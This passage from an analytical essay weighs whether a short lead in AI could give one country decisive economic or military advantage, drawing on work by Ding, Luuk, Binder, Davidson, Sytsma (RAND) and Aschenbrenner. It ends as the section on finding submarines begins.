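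Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. An AI's power likewise depends on what people let it do. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they reject the claim that a few months' lead could be critical. They think competition between great powers depends more on which country uses AI better than on which builds it first.

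This case is strong for whole economies. It is weaker for a leader that needs only a few hundred people to use its AI, and *AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military uses. In a July 2026 keynote (AI as Normal Technology, *What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, as an example. The first premise of the argument for decisive advantage is that a discontinuity like this will happen.

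So far, automation has changed work more than results. Narayanan pointed out in 2026 that AI was writing nearly all the code at many software companies, but that they were releasing products only moderately faster and it was unclear how much their users had gained. He sees a similar pattern in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas. Anthropic's staff likewise estimated that their own work had sped up far more than the progress of the company's models.

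### Ding on invention and national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's power depends more on how widely it uses new technology than on whether it invents the technology first. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, divides the indicators in a global innovation index into those that measure invention and those that measure the capacity to adopt new technology. China's average world rank was 13.8 on the invention indicators, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 on the adoption indicators, compared with America's 26.9. Ding thinks analysts overestimated the Soviet Union after the Second World War because they looked mainly at indicators of invention.

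A country can also use other countries' inventions. Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad.

Some of Ding's evidence about China is dated. His figures for cloud computing come from 2018, when American firms were more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use it. In *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*, Campbell (2026) described China as betting on scale, speed and real-world adoption while the United States chased breakthroughs. Ding also told the senators that Chinese language models were years behind American ones, but they are now months behind. The smaller gap makes his main point more important, because two countries with almost the same AI will differ mostly in how they use it.

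Ding warned that his testimony has less bearing on military power, where being first may matter more. But he noted that the first army to field an advanced system can still take a long time to equip all its units with it.

### How many experiments intelligence can save

Before anyone can use a new weapon or material, someone has to find out whether it works. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, simulated this step in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). In the simulation, artificial agents made discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. Each run contained 100 real hypotheses, and most runs also contained 300 or 900 worthless ones. Agents could test some hypotheses only after confirming others.

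In this model, intelligence is the probability β that an agent picks the most valuable hypothesis available instead of picking at random. Luuk set β at 0.1 for a "regular" agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. A test takes equally long whoever chooses it, one unit of time in digital research and 100 in physical research. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would succeed, the chance that the next test succeeds is

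β + (1−β)r.

When half of the hypotheses would succeed, this gives the superintelligent agent a 95% chance of success and the regular agent 55%, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. When one in a hundred would succeed, the chances are about 90% and 11%, and it is 8.3 times as fast. The speed ratio cannot exceed nine (0.9/0.1).

Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each at five levels of intelligence, 3,000 runs in all. The table gives the average time the two agents needed to make every useful discovery open to them:

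| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no worthless hypotheses | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most facts known, many worthless hypotheses | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital research, few facts known | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with compulsory approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical research, few facts known | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with compulsory approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

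Intelligence gives a large speed-up only when the search is hard and noisy. The superintelligent agent takes almost the same time in the first two scenarios, but its advantage grows in the second because the regular agent wastes time on worthless hypotheses. In physical research, hard searches also tend to involve slow tests. Even an agent that always picked the most valuable hypothesis needed 902 units of time in physical research, compared with 9.4 in digital research.

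Those 902 units equal about nine tests, and the superintelligent agent's 979 equal about ten. If a test takes a week, the superintelligent agent finishes in ten weeks, inside a three-month window, while the regular agent needs 20 months. If a test takes a month, the superintelligent agent needs ten months and misses the window. We can't learn from the model which test length is more realistic, because Luuk chose the length.

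The time needed for real tests varies widely. In drug research, according to Luuk, synthesis takes days to weeks, toxicity testing takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. A leader designing a weapon could skip the trials because it has no patients to protect, but it would still have to find out whether the weapon worked.

The ninefold ceiling also depends on the model's settings. Compared with a nearly random agent (β = 0.0009), the superintelligent agent was 82 times as fast in physical research. Nobody knows which value of β describes human scientists. The model does show, almost by arithmetic, that if a discovery requires ten tests in sequence and no test can be shortened, no amount of intelligence can produce the discovery in less time than the ten tests take.

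People who expect short delays doubt that tests must be so slow or so numerous. With millions of cheap AI workers, a leader could analyse each result more thoroughly, simulate most experiments and run only the rest in a laboratory. It could also invent better instruments. Luuk replies that validating a new instrument also takes time, but he concedes that later tests could then be much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. The simulation also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

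Running many tests at once would also speed up physical research, if the tests didn't depend on one another's results. But it would make the leader's intelligence less of an advantage, because it helps a poor guesser more than a good one. The regular agent needed about 88 physical tests where the superintelligent one needed ten, so a follower with nine times as many laboratories could make up much of the difference by running more tests at once.

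*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, predicts that AI will bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. According to the paper, human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort would still be growing at least 25-fold a year when it matched human effort. Progress would be fastest in fields where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology. It would be slower in drug development and particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments.

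If a century of technological progress took a decade, technology would advance ten times as fast as normal, and three months would bring two and a half years of ordinary progress. To gain the thirty-year lead that Kokotajlo considers decisive in those three months, a leader would need technology to advance 120 times as fast as normal, including the parts that depend on experiments.

### Robots that build robots

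Once an invention works, the leader has to manufacture it. Today the supply of workers limits how fast industry can grow, since a new factory needs people to run it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that AI will remove this limit. An AI that can do any job remotely should also be able to control a robot, and robots can build more robots and factories.

Robots are already fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of work around the clock. Binder considers controlling robots the harder problem. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement. Newer robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard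 boxes, but they are still far from being able to run a steelworks. Binder thinks current AI is not close to doing all human cognitive work.

Binder used the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. By this estimate, an economy that makes all its own machines and materials could double at most about once a year, using 2017 production methods and no new science. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If an automated economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months.

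Industrial growth could not start at full speed, because today's factories make too few of the machines that make other machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder modelled the transition, using the output of electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. That output took 4.3 years to double after full automation, or 2.4 years if all equipment ran day and night. Large factories usually take one to two years to build, and six months at best. Including plausible construction delays lengthened the 2.4 years to about four. The second doubling took roughly two more years. The number of robots grew faster, from almost none to about 20 million by the fourth year.

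Later growth could be quicker than once a year, since engineers would redesign production for machines instead of people. Binder's central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* is a doubling every four to eight months. The formula for exponential growth turns these doubling times into a leader's advantage in physical output, provided the follower goes through the same expansion later:

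| Doubling time | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years (first doubling) | 1.04 | 1.4 |
| 20 months (half of output reinvested) | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 year (2017 methods) | 1.2 | 4 |
| 4 to 8 months (redesigned production) | 1.3 to 1.7 | 8 to 64 |

Even at the fastest of these rates, a three-month lead doesn't double the leader's relative output. A two-year lead could be overwhelming, but only after several years of building.

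Forethought's Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases of industrial expansion. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without them, and finally machines manufacture things with atomic precision. They discuss a case for doubling times of a week in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* At that rate, a three-month lead would mean an 8,000-fold advantage. But an economy starting from today's factories would first go through slower doublings, and a follower three months behind would be going through them too.

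The first phase is more feasible during a short lead because it uses existing workers and machines. A superintelligent manager could instruct mechanics through an earpiece without waiting for robots to be built. Progress would still be limited by the number of machine tools and by how quickly people will take orders from an AI.

Some economists doubt that growth would explode at all. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that "weak links" would limit it, because when production requires many different tasks, the ones that improve slowest hold back the rest. Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks can do the remaining ones. If people still have to do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. That argument holds up well over a decade, but moving most of the workforce into new jobs would take far longer than three months. Chip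 factories might be another weak link. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* had expected them to be the main bottleneck, but on reflection thought they were unlikely to prevent a fairly fast expansion.

Binder treats slow uptake as minor. He writes that nobody knows whether AI will match human workers in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of delay are "a rounding error" by comparison. This is reasonable for a forecast of the world economy, but a delay of even one year is four times as long as a three-month lead.

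### When slow uptake helps the follower

Suppose a leader reaches superintelligence three months before its follower, and each then needs three years to build an automated arms industry. The leader finishes three months earlier, when the follower's industry is nearly complete. If the follower can build its industry in two and a half years, because it has more factories or fewer planning disputes, it finishes three months before the leader. Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win industrial dominance in this way.

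The leader can avoid this delay if it needs neither factories nor wide adoption. Luuk accepts this for software, where a test may take seconds and an AI can run thousands at once. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network without needing customers, soldiers or new equipment. AI research can also avoid the delay, since a company can use its own inventions in its own data centres. Anthropic expects that a government could field new military capabilities within weeks, which is plausible if they run on equipment the army already owns, but much less plausible if someone has to manufacture the equipment.

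Slow adoption of new technology would delay a leader's robot economy, but in a conflict over software it can help the leader, because it would also delay its rivals' defences. An attacker needs one team and one way in, while defenders have to repair computers in thousands of organisations, many of which install updates late.

Rivals can protect their most important systems by deliberately slowing some steps. In Luuk's digital scenario, compulsory approvals at ten key points made the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long and the regular agent 1.6 times as long. The superintelligent agent wasted little time on bad guesses, so waiting for approval took up most of its schedule. Luuk recommends physical keys and rules that require several people to authorise a dangerous action. These measures give some protection even against an attacker that already controls the computers, as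 long as it can't trick the people who hold the keys.

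## Whether the leading country could outgrow all others

A country might come to dominate the world without fighting anyone or breaking any international rule. If its economy grew so much faster than the rest that it produced nearly all of the world's output, no coalition could afford to compete with it. Tom Davidson examined this route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, where he called his conclusions "lightly held". He set aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader before it got too far ahead.

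### How a larger economy could pull away

Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so if one country's output is eight times another's and both grow by 3% a year, the ratio will still be eight in a century.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country can already invest its output in more machines, but not in a larger population. With such AI it could also invest in more labour, which would produce more output to fund still more labour. He argues that this loop, combined with the feedback loops economies already have, would make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the models on both sides and calls their forecasts of output "radically assumption-sensitive".

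To illustrate the effect on countries of different sizes, Davidson used a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, and k is a constant. At any moment the country's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose that two economies produce 60% and 40% of the world's output, so that Y₀ is 0.6 for the leader and 0.4 for the follower. At t = 1.5/k, the leader's output is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and the follower's is 0.4/(1 − 0.6) = 1, which gives the leader about 86% of the total. At t = 1.65/k it has 98%. If the leader's economy grows by 3% a year at the start, k is 0.05 and the equation gives these figures:

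| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| 20 (t = 1/k) | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| 30 (t = 1.5/k) | 6 | 1 | 86% | 30% | 5% |
| 33 (t = 1.65/k) | 60 | 1.18 | 98% | 300% | 5.9% |

The leader's share rises by nine percentage points in the first twenty years and by twelve in the last three. The follower's output never falls and nearly triples overall, but the leader's output becomes infinite in the equation four months after the date in the table's last row.

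The same result follows from a time lead. Davidson points out that an economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it at 3% growth. If both go through the same acceleration 14 years apart, and output eventually doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, with an economy 128 times as large.

But the acceleration has to last long enough. In Davidson's equation, a leader must grow 16-fold to reach 90% of world output if it starts with 60%, and about 200-fold if it starts with 51%. If growth levels off earlier, the leader will still have substantial rivals.

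All of this assumes that the two economies don't trade and that no technology spreads between them. Large economies don't generally outgrow small ones today, partly because small ones use technology developed elsewhere. Davidson therefore spent most of his essay on objections.

### Trade and the need for half the world

If countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concluded that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It could then pull ahead even without trade, so it could accept only deals that preserved its lead.

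He thought the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 72% and China to 67%. This is weak support, because Britain's rise took four centuries and its share never came near half.

A bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia looks closer to the threshold, with 50.5% by Davidson's figures, but by his equation it would still have to grow about 400-fold to reach 90%. If the bloc first doubled its output while everyone else stood still, it would have 67%, and a further eightfold increase would take it to 90%. Binder's estimates for the first doubling of an automated economy range from two to four years, so doubling before others began to accelerate would require a much longer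 lead than any AI company has now.

The country with the best AI may also not have the most economic growth. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) describes simulations of the American and Chinese economies in which the United States keeps a stable lead in output as long as AI assists human workers. Once AI agents produce things independently in these simulations, growth depends more on how many agents a country has and how capable they are, and China could narrow the gap or, under certain conditions, overtake the United States.

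### Could a leader manage without everyone else?

Davidson's second objection was that no country makes everything it needs. If America were cut off from ASML, for example, it would have to rediscover how to build the company's lithography machines. Davidson supposed that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have most of the world's output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It might avoid the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually, or by using the threat of withdrawal to get a favourable deal.

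The example depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it while the others lost half of theirs, each side would be left with 20% of the original total. A leader that depends on a few foreign suppliers could easily lose a larger share than the others. The reply is more convincing for a bloc that includes those suppliers.

### Spread to rivals

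Davidson found the third objection, the spread of technology, the hardest to answer. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The leading country's government could try to stop its companies from selling abroad. Otherwise they would keep selling, because each sale makes the seller richer, while the harm from foreigners learning how the product works falls on the whole country.

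He also expected most of the new industry to be outside the leading country. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by working with foreign ones. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build robots, which would build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the profit. Even if American companies owned the factories, the German government could tax them.

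Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the factories would be on foreign soil but didn't think it would matter. He pointed out that Europeans once built railways, mines and plantations across Africa, America and India, and that much of this was peaceful trade. Davidson called the comparison "chilling". It supports Kokotajlo's view only if the host countries cannot tax or seize what foreigners have built, so the peaceful route relies on some power besides economic growth.

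In an October 2026 Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54% expected AI to bring significant gains in growth and productivity to many or nearly all G20 economies over the next decade, according to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026). But the head of the International Monetary Fund, Kristalina Georgieva, warned the same month that the benefits were concentrating in a small group, according to *AI boom fuelling global growth but widening economic divide, IMF warns* (Patel, 2026). Neither forecast is about an economy that AI runs by itself.

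### The fear of setting a precedent

If 51 of 100 equally rich people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later form their own bloc and outgrow the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer that no bloc forms in the first place. Bostrom made a similar point about conspirators who seize power by force.

Davidson gave four reasons why this fear might not stop a bloc. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that gives no smaller group a reason to break away. AI might let them make binding promises to stay together. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from seceding. He found the arguments from ideology and government most persuasive.

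A commenter on Davidson's post doubted that a government would hold on to this power. The commenter asked why a small group that owned the AI and most of the wealth would keep supporting the rest of the country, and what a relatively poor population could do about it. A smaller group would also find it easier to keep its technology secret.

Davidson concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The United States would have to make itself poorer in the short run and shut out friendly democracies, which many Americans would oppose. He thought the most likely version was a bloc of the United States and its allies that extended today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Alternatively, a small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to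 run its government and economy, which would make it easier to block trade. He remained "pretty unsure" whether the spread of technology would keep an American-led bloc below 90% of world output.

### Kokotajlo's case for a six-month lead

Kokotajlo thought the effort needed was much smaller, because he expected the leader to be building robot factories before its software levelled off. He argued that by the time a follower six months behind had comparable AI, the leader would own more than half of the world's capital, weighted by its usefulness for further growth, and could cut everyone else off. He expected this to work even for a small country with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. His example assumed that Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States more than ten times as much, but he conceded that the United States would catch up fairly fast.

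Davidson agreed that a leader with over half of the useful capital within six months of the levelling-off could outgrow the world. He was less sure that capital could double in under three months so soon. A country with a quarter of the world's capital would have to triple its stock to match everyone else's combined. Doing so in six months would mean doubling every 3.8 months, several times faster than Binder's estimates for the start of an industrial expansion. Kokotajlo's weighting makes the target easier to reach, because hardly anyone yet owns robots that can build robots, and the first country to make a few million would have most of them. But its rivals would still have ordinary factories in which to build their own.

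Kokotajlo also put the chance of a much faster path at between 5% and 50%. Superintelligent AI might work out the theory of tiny self-copying machines in advance, run the few necessary experiments in thousands of laboratories at once, and have the machines working in under three months.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much existing companies could demand for their help. A leader would expand faster with the knowledge and equipment of a firm like ASML, but the firm could ask for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could hack the firm, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson pointed out that such companies already keep secrets on computers without internet connections and in people's heads, and that their factories contain many years' worth of their suppliers'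 output. Rebuilding such a factory would take many months, even with better AI.

Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage its rivals' AI for years, leaving companies like ASML with nobody else to deal with. This may be right, but by doing so the leader would no longer be taking the peaceful route.

### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that could collect the rest would have up to a billion times as much energy. Davidson suggested that the leading country might use a temporary advantage to claim most of it.

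Claiming resources in space could matter even if no country gained a larger share than it already had. Suppose the United States reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once technology approaches its limits, other countries catch up and the American share falls. But if the United States claims 90% of the solar system's resources while it is still ahead, its share no longer depends on better technology, and its lead becomes permanent.

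Davidson was less certain that a country with 60% of output could take nearly everything. Other countries would have reason to resist, since they could foresee what the leader could do to them afterwards. He left open whether the leader might get around this by promising to respect their sovereignty, or through a large advantage from arriving first. A claim in space lasts only if its owner can defend it or others choose to respect it, so the argument explains how dominance could become permanent better than how a country would gain it.

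### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson's equation leaves out the spread of technology, the objection that worried him most. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models the forces that widen a lead together with those that close it. It defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a regime in which economic feedback widens an early lead in AI until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance. The definition depends on whether the gap is growing or shrinking, so the leader need not pass any particular threshold of capability.

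He follows three main gaps between a leader and a follower:

- the technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI and production methods are
- the deployment gap, z, is how much more AI labour the leader's economy uses (deployment is his word for uptake)
- the hardware gap, h, is how much more equipment the leader has to run AI on.

The gaps are natural logarithms of ratios, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the income gap, y, is x + z. A leader with a twofold advantage in both technology and deployment therefore has four times the follower's income. If investment responds slowly, a separate gap in ordinary capital builds up.

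After the initial head start fades, the gaps change at these rates:

- technology: λₓx + βz
- deployment: ρx + λ_z z
- hardware: μy + λₕh

Each λ describes how a gap would change if left to itself. It is negative when imitation and catch-up investment close the gap. With λₓ at −0.14, the technology gap halves in five years. A positive λₓ represents an intelligence explosion. The other terms link the gaps. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI, ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. When the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, a further term slows deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

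If hardware is plentiful and investment fast, the gaps close only when

λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ.

Suppose that λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2, which by itself would halve each gap in about three and a half years. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the gaps close. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps grow by about 10% a year, even though rivals copy the technology as quickly as before. At that rate a gap doubles in about seven years. Because the gaps are measured in logarithms, doubling the income gap squares the ratio of incomes, so a country with twice its rivals' income would have four times their income after seven years and 16 times after fourteen.

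Sytsma calls this loop between use and improvement a development flywheel. A hardware shortage interrupts it but allows another loop, in which income pays for hardware, the hardware runs more AI, and using the AI improves the technology. With fast investment, this second loop widens the gap when βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ). If λₓ and λₕ are both −0.2 and learning is very strong (β = 0.9), μ has to exceed about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale means spending roughly 3.6% of national output on AI infrastructure each year. World spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4% of output in late 2025.

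### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, every value in a range being equally likely:

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λₓ (technology gap) | −0.30 to 0.50 | depreciation of research at the low end, forecasts of a software explosion at the high end |
| λ_z (deployment gap) | −0.36 to −0.09 | the adoption of smartphones |
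| λₕ (hardware gap) | −0.37 to −0.10 | construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| β and ρ (learning, and use of better AI) | 0 to 1 | no precedent |
| μ (income into hardware) | 0.003 to 0.1 | from current spending to wartime mobilisation |
| output of an AI worker compared with a person | 1 to 16 | four times the working hours and up to four times the efficiency |

In the simulations, the leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Over twenty years, the gap closed in 21% of them, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 51%. In the remaining 28%, the two countries were technically diverging, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years.

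A longer head start hardly affected whether the gap closed, but it did affect how far the gap grew. With fast investment, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46% of simulations and a 24-month one in 62%. With slow investment, the figures were 39% and 58%. This supports the idea that a small lead can be enough, but the equations practically guarantee that result. Their stability conditions don't depend on the size of the lead, so any lead grows if conditions favour divergence.

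A leading country that starts level with the follower must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to have an economy a hundred times as large in twenty years. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimated that economies in which AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce would have a growth advantage of at least 25 percentage points by 2045 over economies that use AI only as a tool. Most of that advantage would disappear if the follower soon had such agents too.

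An intelligence explosion was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82, the hardware loop accounted for 80 and the development flywheel for two. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter summary in the newsletter of RAND's AGI centre, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest simulation took about three years. A leader whose only advantage is economic would need its lead to keep compounding for years, far longer than the few months in Bostrom's faster scenarios.

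These frequencies depend on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so they are not probabilities for the real world. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five-eighths of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion. Roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the others. If the range had included no positive values, the overall frequency would have been about a tenth as large. The contrast between the two groups is more useful. Without an explosion, extreme divergence is possible but rare, even though many of the simulations assumed strong learning from deployment.

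The upper limit for λₓ is also shaky. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that software doubles in efficiency every six months, and assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower imitates the leader, which gives about 0.5. The one-quarter figure isn't based on any measurement. The calculation also gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, whereas the model gets that speed by multiplying λₓ by the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

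### When the follower could still respond

Sytsma took the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap and ran them again, with the follower responding once the leader had five times its income. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, slows its research and makes new data centres harder to build. In "ecosystem containment", it uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20:

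| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | weak | 3% | 30% |
| | medium | 6% | 68% |
| | strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | strong | 0.8% | 19% |

If there is no explosion, the lead depends on a chain of investment, hardware and learning, which the follower can break at several points. In an explosion, the technology gap widens by itself, so measures against hardware or sales don't remove the cause. When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in cases with an explosion and 6.9 years in cases without one.

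Part of this contrast comes from how Sytsma defined denial. The strong version lowers λₓ by 0.06, while λₓ can reach 0.5 in an explosion. A follower that stole the leader's methods or halted its research might lower λₓ by much more. The simulations show that modest restrictions fail against an explosion, but Sytsma didn't simulate drastic ones.

Sytsma concluded that the timing of a response matters more than its strength. This fits the explosion cases fairly well, since strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps when the follower acted early, twice as many as when it waited until the fivefold point. Strength mattered a great deal in the cases without an explosion, where strong denial begun at the fivefold point worked three times as often as weak denial. Starting strong denial earlier made little difference in those cases.

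It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such restrictions. It would need to control something the leader couldn't replace, as the United States and its allies do with advanced chips. There would be fewer such things as the leader became more self-sufficient.

### AI as a perfect substitute for people

The most important assumption in Sytsma's model is that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so an economy can add AI workers indefinitely without running short of people for the remaining tasks. He chose this as a limiting case, in line with common definitions of artificial general intelligence. In an appendix, he concluded that a decisive advantage remains possible if AI is a good but imperfect substitute, although its timing would change. He did not repeat the simulations under that assumption.

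If some essential tasks always needed a person, extra AI would raise output only up to a ceiling set by the number of people, as in Jones and Tonetti's argument about weak links. The leading country could not get 100 times ahead just by deploying more AI. It would also have to make the people doing those tasks far more productive.

Sytsma also held the rate of imitation constant, however large the gap became. In reality, a follower has more to copy when it is further behind. He noted that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, fewer cases would diverge, and those that did would settle at a very large but finite gap. Catching up could instead get harder if the follower could no longer understand the leader's technology, as Bostrom and Kokotajlo expect.

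The model contains only two blocs and does not explicitly include trade between them. It has no third countries that could ally with the follower or sell to both sides. It also assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want. Sytsma did not claim that a hundredfold income gap would let the leader coerce anyone. He thought coercion would depend on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices.

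## Whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear-armed states

The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, ten times the income gap classed as extreme in Sytsma's simulations. They still can't make North Korea give up anything its government considers vital, largely because it has nuclear weapons. A leader that had outgrown every other economy might face the same obstacle. The argument's fifth premise is that superintelligence would overcome it, leaving existing powers unable to deter or stop the leader.

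### Aschenbrenner's military argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner defends this premise most directly. In *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best humans. If they worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He concludes that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years.

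At that speed, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, but a three-month lead equals only two and a half years. Aschenbrenner has a separate reason for thinking it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The first superintelligent systems might then be enough by themselves for a decisive advantage, even before they were widely used, because they could shut down an enemy's armed forces by hacking.

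Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He suggests better sensors could find the weapons, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build enough interceptors to stop any remaining missiles. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow things down. He covers this in a single paragraph, and most of the detailed analysis comes from specialists in nuclear policy.

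### How a weaker state deters a stronger one

A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. A *second strike* is the opponent's retaliation with whatever survives. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a successful first strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours, since the defender would be at the mercy of the attacker's remaining weapons. But if enough of the defender's weapons survive, the attacker loses its own cities. During the Cold War, each superpower could expect this if it attacked. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider that expectation central to how the two avoided total war.

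A state therefore needs only some weapons that will survive the worst attack its opponent can make, even if the opponent has more weapons or better ones. The United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology director, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast how AI might affect nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy said that disputes between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side will run the greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but if the United States pushes Russia on something Russia cares about enough, Russia can threaten steps that make nuclear war more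 likely. A stronger state can still win many lesser disputes, but it can't safely threaten a nuclear rival's territory or the survival of its government.

A state that leads in AI has no decisive strategic advantage over a rival that can still destroy its cities, however far behind the rival's AI may be. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. They add that military capability would also have to grow extremely fast. If it rose gradually, rivals could see early on who was going to win and intervene, and the advances would probably spread across borders. Katzke and Futerman present these conditions as assumptions that people who want to race for superintelligence must make, and don't argue that superintelligence will meet them.

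### Finding submarines

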